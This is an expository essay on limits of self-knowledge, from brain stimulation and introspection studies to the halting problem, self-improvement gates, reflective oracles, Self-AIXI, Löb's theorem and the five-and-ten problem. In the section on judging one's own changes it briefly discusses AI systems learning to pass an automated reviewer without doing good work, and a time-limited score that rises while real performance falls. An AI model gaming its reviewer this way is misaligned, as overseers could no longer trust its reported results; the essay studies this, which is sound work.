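Deep brain stimulation acts on the brain more directly. A surgeon implants electrodes, and a device under the skin sends electrical pulses through them. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Some patients can adjust the stimulation with a handheld controller, within limits set by a clinician.

In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She found that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. She began to stimulate herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she asked her family to keep the device from her, but then demanded it back.

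Matthis Synofzik and colleagues reported a calmer case in 2012. Doctors adjusted the stimulator of a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety while he described how he felt. At a high setting he felt overwhelmed by happiness, and he agreed that this was too much. Later he asked the doctors to turn it up a little so he would feel happier over the coming weeks. They refused because his symptoms were already under control.

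Both patients knew more about the effect of what they were doing than Shibata's volunteers did, since they could feel the result. They did not perceive what the current did to their neurons, and did not need to, because they could go by how it felt. In February 2025, American regulators approved a system for Parkinson's disease that records brain signals and adjusts its own stimulation, so the patient does not have to make each adjustment.

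### Changing through reasons

People usually change themselves without trying to alter their brains directly. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder might go to a therapist who persuades her to touch a door handle and then not wash her hands. If she does this repeatedly and nothing terrible happens, she may stop feeling that she has to wash. In 1992, Lewis Baxter and colleagues scanned patients before and after treatment. Activity in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, fell both in patients who improved with this kind of therapy and in those who improved on the drug fluoxetine.

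The two treatments can therefore have a similar effect on the brain, but the patient acts on a reason for touching the handle only in therapy, where the result gives her evidence about the danger. The change in her caudate nucleus is a by-product she may never have heard of. But therapy does not work only through reasons, because repeated exposure can reduce fear even when the person was already convinced there was no danger.

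Habits combine reasons and repetition in a similar way. Ruth, the manager who trusts her first impressions too much, might read about the interview with the cold teacher and decide to score applicants' written answers before she meets them. At first she has to remind herself, but after a few months she does it without thinking. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people would correct for influences like these if they knew about them. Ruth still cannot feel the influence, but she has learned about it from other people's experiments and arranged her work so that it matters less.

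People may also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had a free choice about writing the essay shifted towards the view they defended, as people in that position tend to do. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one, although their answers from that week showed that they had changed. Students in the control group remembered their earlier views accurately.

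## What can a system not find out about itself?

People misjudge themselves partly because they cannot observe the processes behind their judgments. A program that has its own source code can analyse or run every line, but may still be unable to predict what it will do.

A program of a few lines can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. With the quine's trick, it could have access to its own code while it runs. Whether it will ever stop depends on a question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742 and that mathematicians still could not answer 250 years later. The difficulty here may just be a lack of ingenuity, but there are other programs for which no amount of ingenuity would settle whether they stop.

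### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose the delivery robot has reached a junction and runs this program:

```
def turn():
    guess = predict(me)
    if guess == "left":
        return "right"
    return "left"
```

Here `me` is the robot's complete program text, which Kleene's theorem lets it have, and `predict` is supposed to work out which way any such program will turn. The robot turns right if `predict` returns "left" and left if it returns "right". If `predict` never returns anything, the robot stays at the junction without a prediction. So `predict` fails on this program, and since the proof assumes nothing about how `predict` works, a better version would fail on a similar program built around it. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a case contradicting whatever output a supposed general procedure gives for it.

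If the robot tried to predict its turn by running a copy of its own program, the copy would reach the same line of code and start another copy, and none of them would ever get to the turn.

An engineer who sees `predict` return "left" can work out that the robot will turn right, and she will be correct as long as her conclusion doesn't reach the robot's program. The robot can't use her method, because any conclusion it reaches before turning affects the turn.

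Few agents set out to defy predictions of their own behaviour. If the last three lines were just `return guess`, any turn that `predict` named would be correct, but only because the program would then take that turn. Some agents do have a reason to defy predictions. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) discusses Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code, they cannot both predict correctly and play to win, because whichever choices they made, the loser would have foreseen the result and switched. The paper quotes Ken Binmore's observation that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

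### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for every program. If one could, we could write a program that applied it to its own text and then did the opposite of what it predicted, making either answer wrong. We can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no general method confirms that a program will run forever.

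Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. "Never returns a route through the kitchen" is such a property. No checker can decide it for every program, because someone could write a planner that runs the checker on its own text. If the checker returns yes, the planner behaves like one that lacks the property, and if the checker returns no, it behaves like one that has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the text itself, such as its length or whether it contains the word `while`, which a program can find by reading the text.

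Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they don't rule out analyzing a particular program. A system may be able to prove a great deal about its own code. For example, the program `print(109)` plainly stops. If programmers use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, every program they write will stop.

Time limits also make the question answerable. A checker can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. This takes the checker more than a million steps, so a program can't run the whole check on itself and still finish within the limit.

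Approximate answers can be useful too, as Lu (2026) shows in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. Lu studies when a learner that asks a teacher questions can do without the teacher. In one example, the learner has to find a hidden yes-or-no rule about whole numbers. It knows that the rule gives yes when a certain selection of a number's last three binary digits contains an odd number of ones, and no otherwise. The true rule uses the last two digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers no, yes, yes. A rule that uses only the third digit from the end gives the same answers but is wrong about 1. These three answers therefore don't identify the rule, but asking about 1 instead of 6 would settle the answer for every whole number.

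That certainty depends on knowing in advance what form the rule can take. Lu proves that no general procedure can produce, for any two programs that always answer yes or no, a finite list of test inputs that would reveal any difference between them. A system comparing its old code with a rewritten version would face this difficulty, and if the two versions never differ, its search for a difference may go on forever.

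Lu's experiments show what a system gains by accepting a small risk of error. In one condition, only 1 percent of the inputs came from the full range of cases. A learner that required certainty, using the inputs it happened to receive, could stop relying on its teacher in under 5 percent of trials. One that tolerated up to 2 percent error could do so in about 91 percent of trials, and its actual error averaged 0.3 percent. But it needed extra answers from the teacher to check its error rate, and it could still be wrong about rare inputs.

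### Judging one's own changes

A system that rewrites itself needs to know whether a proposed change is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate, a program that reads the current agent and a candidate replacement, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the candidate. Each program *p* gets a very simple score, *J*(*p*), which is 1 if *p* halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A candidate *q* improves on *p* if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). Ideally the gate would be sound (it accepts only improvements) and complete (it accepts all of them).

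Their first theorem is that no gate can be both. Let `old` be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0, and consider this candidate:

```
def candidate(x):
    if gate(old, me) == "accept":
        return 0
    return 1
```

The gate always halts, so the candidate does too. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no better than `old`, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

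The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as one program can score higher than another. The candidate behaves like the worse program if accepted and like the better one if rejected. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, but they also construct the candidate explicitly, which lets them test several ways around the result.

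A searcher could be given an easier task than judging every candidate. It would only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Even if it can read the program that generates the list, it can still fail. The first proposal could be a program that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if not, and every other proposal could be a copy of `old`. If the searcher picks the first proposal, it has picked a failure, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement.

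Making the gate random doesn't help either. Suppose a gate always halts, but flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. Another program could work through every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely answer, and that program would be a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate from which candidates it accepts.

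Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that rejects every change is sound and one that accepts every change is complete. A gate that requires a proof of improvement can be sound and still let some changes through, but it will miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorem covers only fully automatic gates, not ones that use human input.

The result shows that every gate fails on some candidate, but not that such candidates are common. The paper links this result to AI systems that learn what an automated reviewer rewards and produce work that passes without being good. That risk is real, but the comparison is loose, because a system can learn to pass an automated review without containing a copy of the reviewer or doing the opposite of its verdict.

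### Improvement under a time limit

Guarantees are possible again if the score has a time limit. Let *J*ₜ(*p*) be 1 only if *p* outputs 1 within *T* steps. A searcher can then examine a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit on generating each one, run each for up to *T* steps, and return the first that scores higher than the current agent. The searcher always halts, and anything it returns has a higher time-limited score. If every proposal is generated in time and at least one scores higher than the current agent, the searcher will find an improvement.

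The contrary candidate no longer causes a problem. To do the opposite of the searcher's verdict, it would have to run the searcher, which takes more than *T* steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

However, a higher limited score does not guarantee better performance. Suppose a test counts only the routes that the delivery robot's planner finds within ten seconds. The original planner finds routes to all six addresses but takes eleven seconds for each, so it scores zero. Each update brings one route under the limit, but the planner no longer finds a route to one of the remaining slow addresses, so the score rises while the robot can reach fewer addresses.

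| Planner | Quick routes (score under the limit) | Slow routes | Addresses with no route | All routes (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

This follows a construction by Moser and colleagues that works for any even number of tasks. Each time, the gate is right that the limited score has gone up, and no candidate is trying to deceive it. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss. The paper leaves open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the timing of these tests.

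### Measuring one's own present state

Other arguments concern a system's current state. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine cannot have complete and current information about itself, even if the laws of physics are deterministic. The delivery robot would run into this difficulty if it tried to save all the contents of its memory to a file in that memory. Saving the file changes the memory, which makes the file out of date, and correcting the file changes the memory again.

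Donald MacKay applied a related idea to people. Suppose a scientist could predict from a woman's brain exactly what she will do. If she came to believe the prediction, her brain would change, and the prediction might no longer hold. The scientist could adjust the prediction to allow for her believing it, but it would then be reliable only if she did believe it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete prediction of her future brain state that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject. His argument assumes that any change in her beliefs involves a change in the part of her brain that the prediction describes.

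Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or by chance. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* describes a measurement as a mapping from states of the system to states of the observer. For example, suppose a robot has ten bits of memory and uses six of them to record what it finds out about that memory. The memory has 1,024 possible states, but the record has only 64, so each state of the record must represent 16 states of the memory on average. If the robot adds bits to the record, it also adds states for the record to describe.

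The argument assumes that everything the observer knows at a given moment is in the observer's own state, and that the rest of the system can vary while that state stays the same. If the robot's other four bits were always copies of four bits in the record, 64 versions would be enough. The theorem does not prevent an outside observer from measuring the whole system, or the robot from reading its battery threshold. It also does not conflict with the quine, which describes its own text but not the changing state of the program as it runs.

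*Undecidable classical properties of observers* proves a similar limit in another way. If an observer detects some property perfectly, he can't perfectly detect the fact that he does. Someone else could test him and give him the result, but then he would have to know that he had read it correctly.

### Random answers and self-prediction

The robot at the junction makes `predict` wrong by doing the opposite of its definite answer. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by allowing some answers to be random. They give programs access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions an ordinary program can't. A program can ask the oracle whether the chance that a given program, possibly itself, outputs 1 is above *p*. The program it asks about may also use the oracle. The oracle must answer 1 (yes) if the chance is above *p* and 0 (no) if it is below *p*. If the chance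 is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

- If *x* is less than 0.5, the program's chance of outputting 1 is above 0.5, so the oracle should always answer 1. But then *x* would be 1.
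- If *x* is more than 0.5, the program's chance is below 0.5, so the oracle should always answer 0. But then *x* would be 0.
- If *x* is 0.5, the program's chance is exactly 0.5, and the oracle may answer at random.

So the oracle has to answer 1 exactly half the time. The paper proves that one oracle, which it calls a reflective oracle, can follow these rules for all such questions at once. The program can use it to learn its odds, but not what it will do on the current run, and if it takes each answer as a forecast of that run, it will be wrong every time.

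An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating itself. Suppose action 0 is worth 0.8 and action 1 is worth 0.6. The agent describes a coin that comes up 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.4, and asks whether that probability is above 0.5. The oracle answers 0, so the agent takes action 0. The method also works when an action's value depends on other agents consulting the same oracle. Two such agents playing Matching Pennies each choose heads half the time, so neither gains by knowing the other's code.

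An oracle that solved the halting problem could predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that use the same oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, report that a program can approximate a suitable reflective oracle more and more closely. But the program can never determine how close its current approximation is.

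### How Self-AIXI learns its own policy

An agent can also learn to predict itself from experience. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones and to those that fit its experience, and plans by searching through all possible futures. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes a variant called Self-AIXI that predicts its own later actions instead of searching for the best ones.

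*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that considers many policies it might be following and gives more weight to those that predict its actions well. Suppose it starts with two policies it considers equally likely, one that turns left 90 percent of the time and one that does so 30 percent of the time. If the agent turns left, the weight of the first rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and the agent now gives itself a 75 percent chance of turning left next time. To choose an action, it estimates for each action how much reward would follow if it then behaved as it predicts, and picks the one with the highest estimate.

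Self-AIXI never reads its own code. It learns about itself from its record of past actions, as an outsider could.

Catt and colleagues claim that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but later work found gaps in the proof. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the proof assumes Self-AIXI's actual policy is among those it considers, without giving a set of policies for which this is true. They use reflective oracles to construct such a set. The original proof also requires the agent's predictions to be reasonable for situations it never enters. An agent that wrongly expects to behave badly after opening a door may never open it, and so never discover its mistake. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests having the agent occasionally take a random action, and shows, without the unjustified assumptions, that its behaviour then becomes nearly optimal in the long run.

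### Placing an idealised agent inside its world

AIXI doesn't need to predict its own actions, because it treats its policy as something outside the world that events can't alter. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. The paper studies joint AIXI, a variant that treats its actions and observations as one sequence produced by a single set of rules, so its own actions are evidence about what kind of world it is in.

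Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a world in which each observation just repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will match its action. The probability it gives to the whole series of observations shrinks towards zero, whereas the probability ordinary AIXI gives stays above a fixed positive value.

The failure has a partial remedy. The predictor that joint AIXI uses always assigns some probability to the sequence ending. Redistributing that probability among the possible next observations lets the agent learn to predict any world without randomness, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to random worlds is an open problem.

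The negative result also depends on the strong assumption that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because AIXI's behaviour is harder to compute than any world it considers, so its own policy isn't among its hypotheses. The sequences that cause the failure are not computable, and joint AIXI might never produce one if it chose its own actions. The paper therefore shows that a guarantee is missing, but not that the agent would behave badly.

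Reflective oracles fill this gap by letting the agent consider worlds as complex as the one it helps to create. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses them to design agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One of these agents, playing against an exact copy of itself, can treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice and cooperate. These agents still need unlimited computing power, as does the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would handle improving itself.

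## Can an agent prove that its own reasoning is sound?

A gate that accepts a change only with a proof of improvement will never accept a bad one if everything its theory proves is true. An agent that relies on such a gate would want to prove this condition too, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove even that it is free of contradictions. Martin Löb strengthened the result in 1955, and his version creates a problem for any agent that wants to rely on its own future reasoning.

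### Arithmetic about proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and a theorem is a sentence that has a proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for reasoning by induction.

Peano arithmetic can express statements about proofs, including its own. Its sentences are about numbers, but a proof is a text, and any text can be encoded as a number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a calculation with *n* can determine whether *n* encodes a proof of the sentence *A*. Peano arithmetic can therefore express "some number encodes a proof of *A*", which logicians write as □*A*.

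□*A* is the claim that a proof of *A* exists, which is different from *A* itself. For example, if *A* is "the delivery robot's new program never drives it into the stairwell", then □*A* is the claim that this can be proved. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, so that □*A* → *A* holds for every *A*. It is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. Soundness is the stronger property, since a consistent theory can still have false theorems.

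Let *T* be any theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, and let ⊢ mean "proves".

- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:** if *T* is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. In symbols, if *T* ⊢ ¬□⊥, then *T* ⊢ ⊥.
- **Löb's theorem:** if *T* proves "if *A* is provable in *T*, then *A*", then *T* proves *A*. In symbols, if *T* ⊢ □*A* → *A*, then *T* ⊢ *A*.

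By Löb's theorem, *T* proves □*A* → *A* only for sentences *A* that it can prove. Gödel's theorem is the case in which *A* is ⊥, because "if a contradiction is provable, then it is true" is equivalent to "no contradiction is provable".

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions that together produce the theorem:

- Self-reference: for any *A*, there is a sentence ψ such that *T* ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → *A*). Logicians construct ψ in much the same way as programmers construct a quine.
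- Distribution: *T* ⊢ □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*).
- Necessitation: if *T* ⊢ *A*, then *T* ⊢ □*A*.
- Positive introspection: *T* ⊢ □*A* → □□*A*.

Now suppose that *T* ⊢ □*A* → *A*, and take the matching ψ. *T* then proves each of these lines:

1. □ψ → □(□ψ → *A*), from self-reference, necessitation and distribution.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □*A*), from line 1 and distribution.
3. □ψ → □*A*, from line 2 and positive introspection.
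4. □ψ → *A*, from line 3 and the supposition.
5. ψ, because line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines ψ.
6. □ψ, from line 5 and necessitation.
7. *A*, from lines 4 and 6.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an agent that acts only on proof, as the Gödel machine, a design for a self-rewriting program, is meant to. Suppose the delivery robot takes an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe. Its engineers offer it a new program, its successor, which plans faster but follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the robot from analysing this one program, and from its text the robot can prove

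successor does *b* → □(*b* is safe).

To approve the successor, it needs

successor does *b* → *b* is safe.

The missing step is that if *T* proves *b* is safe, then *b* is safe, or □(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe, for every action *b* the successor might choose. If *T* proves this step when *b* is driving down the stairs, then by Löb's theorem *T* also proves that driving down the stairs is safe. If *T* proves the same step for every sentence, not just those about safety, then it proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

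The robot could avoid the missing step by predicting exactly what the successor will do and proving each action safe in advance, but if it could do that, it would have little need for a better planner. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the term Vingean reflection for trusting a future self to pursue one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. They compare it to planning a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step.

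An agent can check its successor's proofs one at a time, but this is tedious. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine can't act on the report until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it can already predict the result. A machine working alone faces the same problem if it has a short proof that another proof exists, but that other proof is too long to write out.

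### Why weaker successors run out

A theory can prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let *T*₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom "if *T*₀ proves *A*, then *A*" for every sentence *A* of arithmetic. *T*₂ adds the same axioms about *T*₁, and so on. A robot that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, which can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. The last robot cannot approve another successor of this kind.

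Starting from *T*₁₀₀₀ only delays the robot's arrival at the end of the chain, and the robot can prove less after each upgrade, although upgrades are supposed to make it more capable. The robot can't move up the chain instead, because *T*₃ proves everything that *T*₂ proves. If *T*₂ could prove that *T*₃ is sound, it could also prove that it is sound itself, which it cannot do.

### A chain of unspecified length

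Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle. One of them leaves the length of the chain open. In a simplified version, *T* contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and for each sentence *A*(κ) it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and *T* proves *A*(κ), then *A*(κ − 1).

The robot now takes an action only if *T* proves that no accident will happen at this step or in the κ steps after it. Suppose a successor takes over at the next step and follows the same rule. Before the successor acts, *T* must prove that no accident will happen at the successor's step or in the κ steps after it. If κ is above 0, the axiom lets the robot conclude that there will be no accident at the successor's step or in the κ − 1 steps after it. These are the κ steps that follow the robot's own step, which it can prove safe directly. If κ is 0, the robot only needs to prove its own step safe. The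 robot can therefore approve a successor with the same theory, and that successor can approve another.

The axioms are safe to add. When κ is 0, they assert nothing. If every theorem is true when κ is 5, then the axioms are true when κ is 6, and so are the theorems that follow from them. The same reasoning applies to each later value of κ, so the guarantee holds for any number of steps. We can make this argument from outside *T*, but the robot can't prove it in *T* because it relies on the soundness of *T*.

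The construction suits goals that consist of avoiding something. It works less well when something has to happen eventually, and this is where too much trust is dangerous. Suppose a robot has to press a button on some day, and each day it may leave the job to the next day's robot. If it trusts the next robot's proofs, it can reason that the next robot will either press the button or wait only after proving that a later one will press it. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every robot reasons like this, and none ever presses the button. With κ, the robot would have to prove that someone presses the button within κ days, which is false if κ is 0 and it waits. That prevents endless delay, but also a sensible delay of one day.

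Demski and Garrabrant call the endless delay the procrastination paradox. They think a successful theory has to avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle. They judge that the results up to 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold rather than look for the best one.

### Asserting without affirming truth

A simpler idea is to let the robot act when *T* proves either that *b* is safe or that "*b* is safe" is provable. Weaver points out that this handles the cases of the assistant and the proof too long to write out, but it leaves two gaps.

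The robot may be able to prove that *T* proves *A*(*n*) for every number *n*, but not that *A*(*n*) is true for every *n*. This happens in every consistent theory of the kind Löb's theorem covers. Let *A*(*n*) be "*n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in *T*". If *n* encodes no such proof, *T* can show this by a finite check. If *n* does encode one, *T* is inconsistent and proves everything, including *A*(*n*). *T* can formalize this argument, so it can prove that every *A*(*n*) is provable in *T*. But if it could also prove "*A*(*n*) for all *n*", it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

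The other gap involves the sentence "*b* is safe, or it is provable that *b* is safe". Either half alone would justify the action, but the robot may have proved the whole sentence without being able to prove either half.

Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, "assertible", which applies to sentences that have a perfect rational justification. His system allows the step from *A* to "*A* is assertible" but not the reverse. It proves, as a single sentence, that all its theorems are assertible, and it also proves that its own consistency is assertible. If the robot may act on "it is assertible that *b* is safe", it can act on its successor's theorems without seeing the proofs.

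However, the system can't conclude that what is assertible is true, because adding that principle would bring back a contradiction. The contradiction comes from a sentence *L* equivalent to "*L* is not assertible". If *L* held, it would be assertible by the permitted step and not assertible by its definition, so the system proves not-*L*. With the principle "if *L* is assertible, then *L*", it would follow that *L* is not assertible, which is equivalent to *L* and so contradicts not-*L*. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false) for statements about assertibility, since otherwise the system would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

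He does show that if the theory he starts from is sound, the enlarged system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. This gives engineers a good reason to grant the wider licence, but only if they accept that the starting theory is sound, and the robot can't supply that premise.

### Giving up positive introspection

Ahrenbach removes one of the four conditions. In the logics of knowledge and belief he studies, □*A* means that an agent knows or believes *A*. Several standard logics meet the conditions once the agent can consider self-referential sentences, and they also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent. Löb's theorem then has unacceptable consequences. In the most common logic of knowledge, "if the agent knows *A*, then *A*" is an axiom for every *A*, so the agent knows everything.

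Ahrenbach's two alternatives drop positive introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that she knows it. In one, she believes *A* only if her beliefs are consistent with her knowing *A*. The other requires only that what she knows is consistent with her knowing *A*. Ahrenbach finds this realistic for people, who often can't tell whether they know something or merely believe it.

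This is less help to an agent that acts on formal proof. Such an agent can't drop positive introspection, because anyone can check a proof mechanically, and Peano arithmetic can prove that the check succeeds. Dropping it doesn't save a logic of knowledge from contradiction either, by a version of an argument from David Kaplan and Richard Montague. Suppose the logic proves that a sentence *S* is equivalent to "the agent does not know *S*". If she knew *S*, then *S* would be true, and she would not know it. So the logic proves that she doesn't know *S*, and therefore proves *S*. By necessitation, she then knows *S*, which is a contradiction. The argument never uses positive introspection, and both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the principles it does use. So although they block Löb's theorem, they can't consistently contain all the self-referential sentences he wants to allow.

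### Trust in degrees

An agent could also settle for probabilities instead of proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. It keeps revising its probabilities so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money from it at limited risk. They also proved that the method has a form of self-trust. Roughly, its current probability for a claim, given that it will later assign the claim at least 90 percent, is about 90 percent or more.

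That nearly gives the robot what it wanted, with confidence in place of certainty, but the guarantee holds only in the long run. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that the method's early beliefs can be almost anything. The method also covers only how to form beliefs, and an agent needs to decide what to do.

*Understanding Trust* defines trust in terms of decisions. An agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. The paper studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. If such an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation, it never gains by modifying itself, as long as its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. The proof takes a few lines, but it does not provide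 Vingean reflection, because the agent has already worked out everything its later self will do.

A more realistic agent chooses each response when the situation arises, and may then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a green button and a red one, and can't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better to press red, so it may end up with $5 when it could have had $10, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

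Demski and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that rule out such traps, the agent would not prefer to modify itself, even though it knows only the rule it will use to choose and not the choices themselves. They acknowledge that the result requires each modification to change only one response and the agent to be able to reason about its own expectations. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

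Later work tries to relax these demands. *Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the last assumption by letting the agent underestimate its future choices, provided the running average of the underestimates shrinks to zero as it learns. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, begun in October 2025, Demski (2025) pursues Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of the agent could communicate. For the logical version, *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) starts with a program that accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove itself safe, then restores its self-trust with a small change.

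### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent that makes no claim about its own soundness. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a $5 or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its very simple universe. In outline, the two programs are:

```
agent():
    search a very long time for a proof, with x and y from 0, 5, 10, of
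        "if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
         if agent() = 10 then universe() = y"
    if some proof has x > y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10

universe():
    return agent()
```

The agent takes the $5 only if it can prove that doing so yields more money than taking the $10. It gets whichever bill it takes. Let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".

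1. Suppose *P* is provable. Then the agent, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0 (or another proof in which *x* is greater than *y*) and takes the 5.
2. If it takes the 5, it gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. Here the first part, "the agent takes the 10", is false.
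4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's theory can prove this by following steps 1 to 3, so it proves □*P* → *P*.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves *P*. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

The agent has made no mistake in logic, and everything it has proved is true. The sentence "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, and the agent doesn't take the 10 because it has proved that sentence. Thinking for longer won't help, since the proof is valid. To choose well, an agent needs both sound reasoning and a way to consider what an action would lead to, even when it can prove that it won't take that action.

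Treating the two bills alike, rather than making $10 the default and requiring a proof only for the $5, does not always prevent the error. An agent could search for any proof of what both actions pay, shortest first, and take the better bill. In this universe it would soon find the straightforward proof and take the $10. But if someone rewrites the universe as a more complicated program that does the same thing, the misleading proof can be shorter because it bypasses the complications.

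Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. If the agent is certain it won't take the 10, calculating its expected payoff given that it does means dividing zero by zero. A little doubt makes the expected payoff defined but does not make it sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong too.

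The agent could occasionally take a random action, at times it can't predict, and learn what happens. This often works, but a random act can have different consequences from a habit. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished, but the agent would not get the job if its code made theft its normal practice.

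People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find the idea of taking the $5 absurd ("I'd have to be blind"), but she still sees that the $5 is worth less. Demski and Garrabrant use the case to show that we lack a good account of how people reason this way so easily. They don't expect future machines to get stuck on such a simple choice.

### Evidence in place of proof

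The robot may not need a proof that its theory is sound. Most people have never seen a proof that arithmetic is consistent, but they rely on it because it has worked well for centuries. Similarly, if the robot's theory has produced ten thousand safety proofs and none has led to an accident, the robot has good reason to trust the next one. It could also test the successor in an empty building first.

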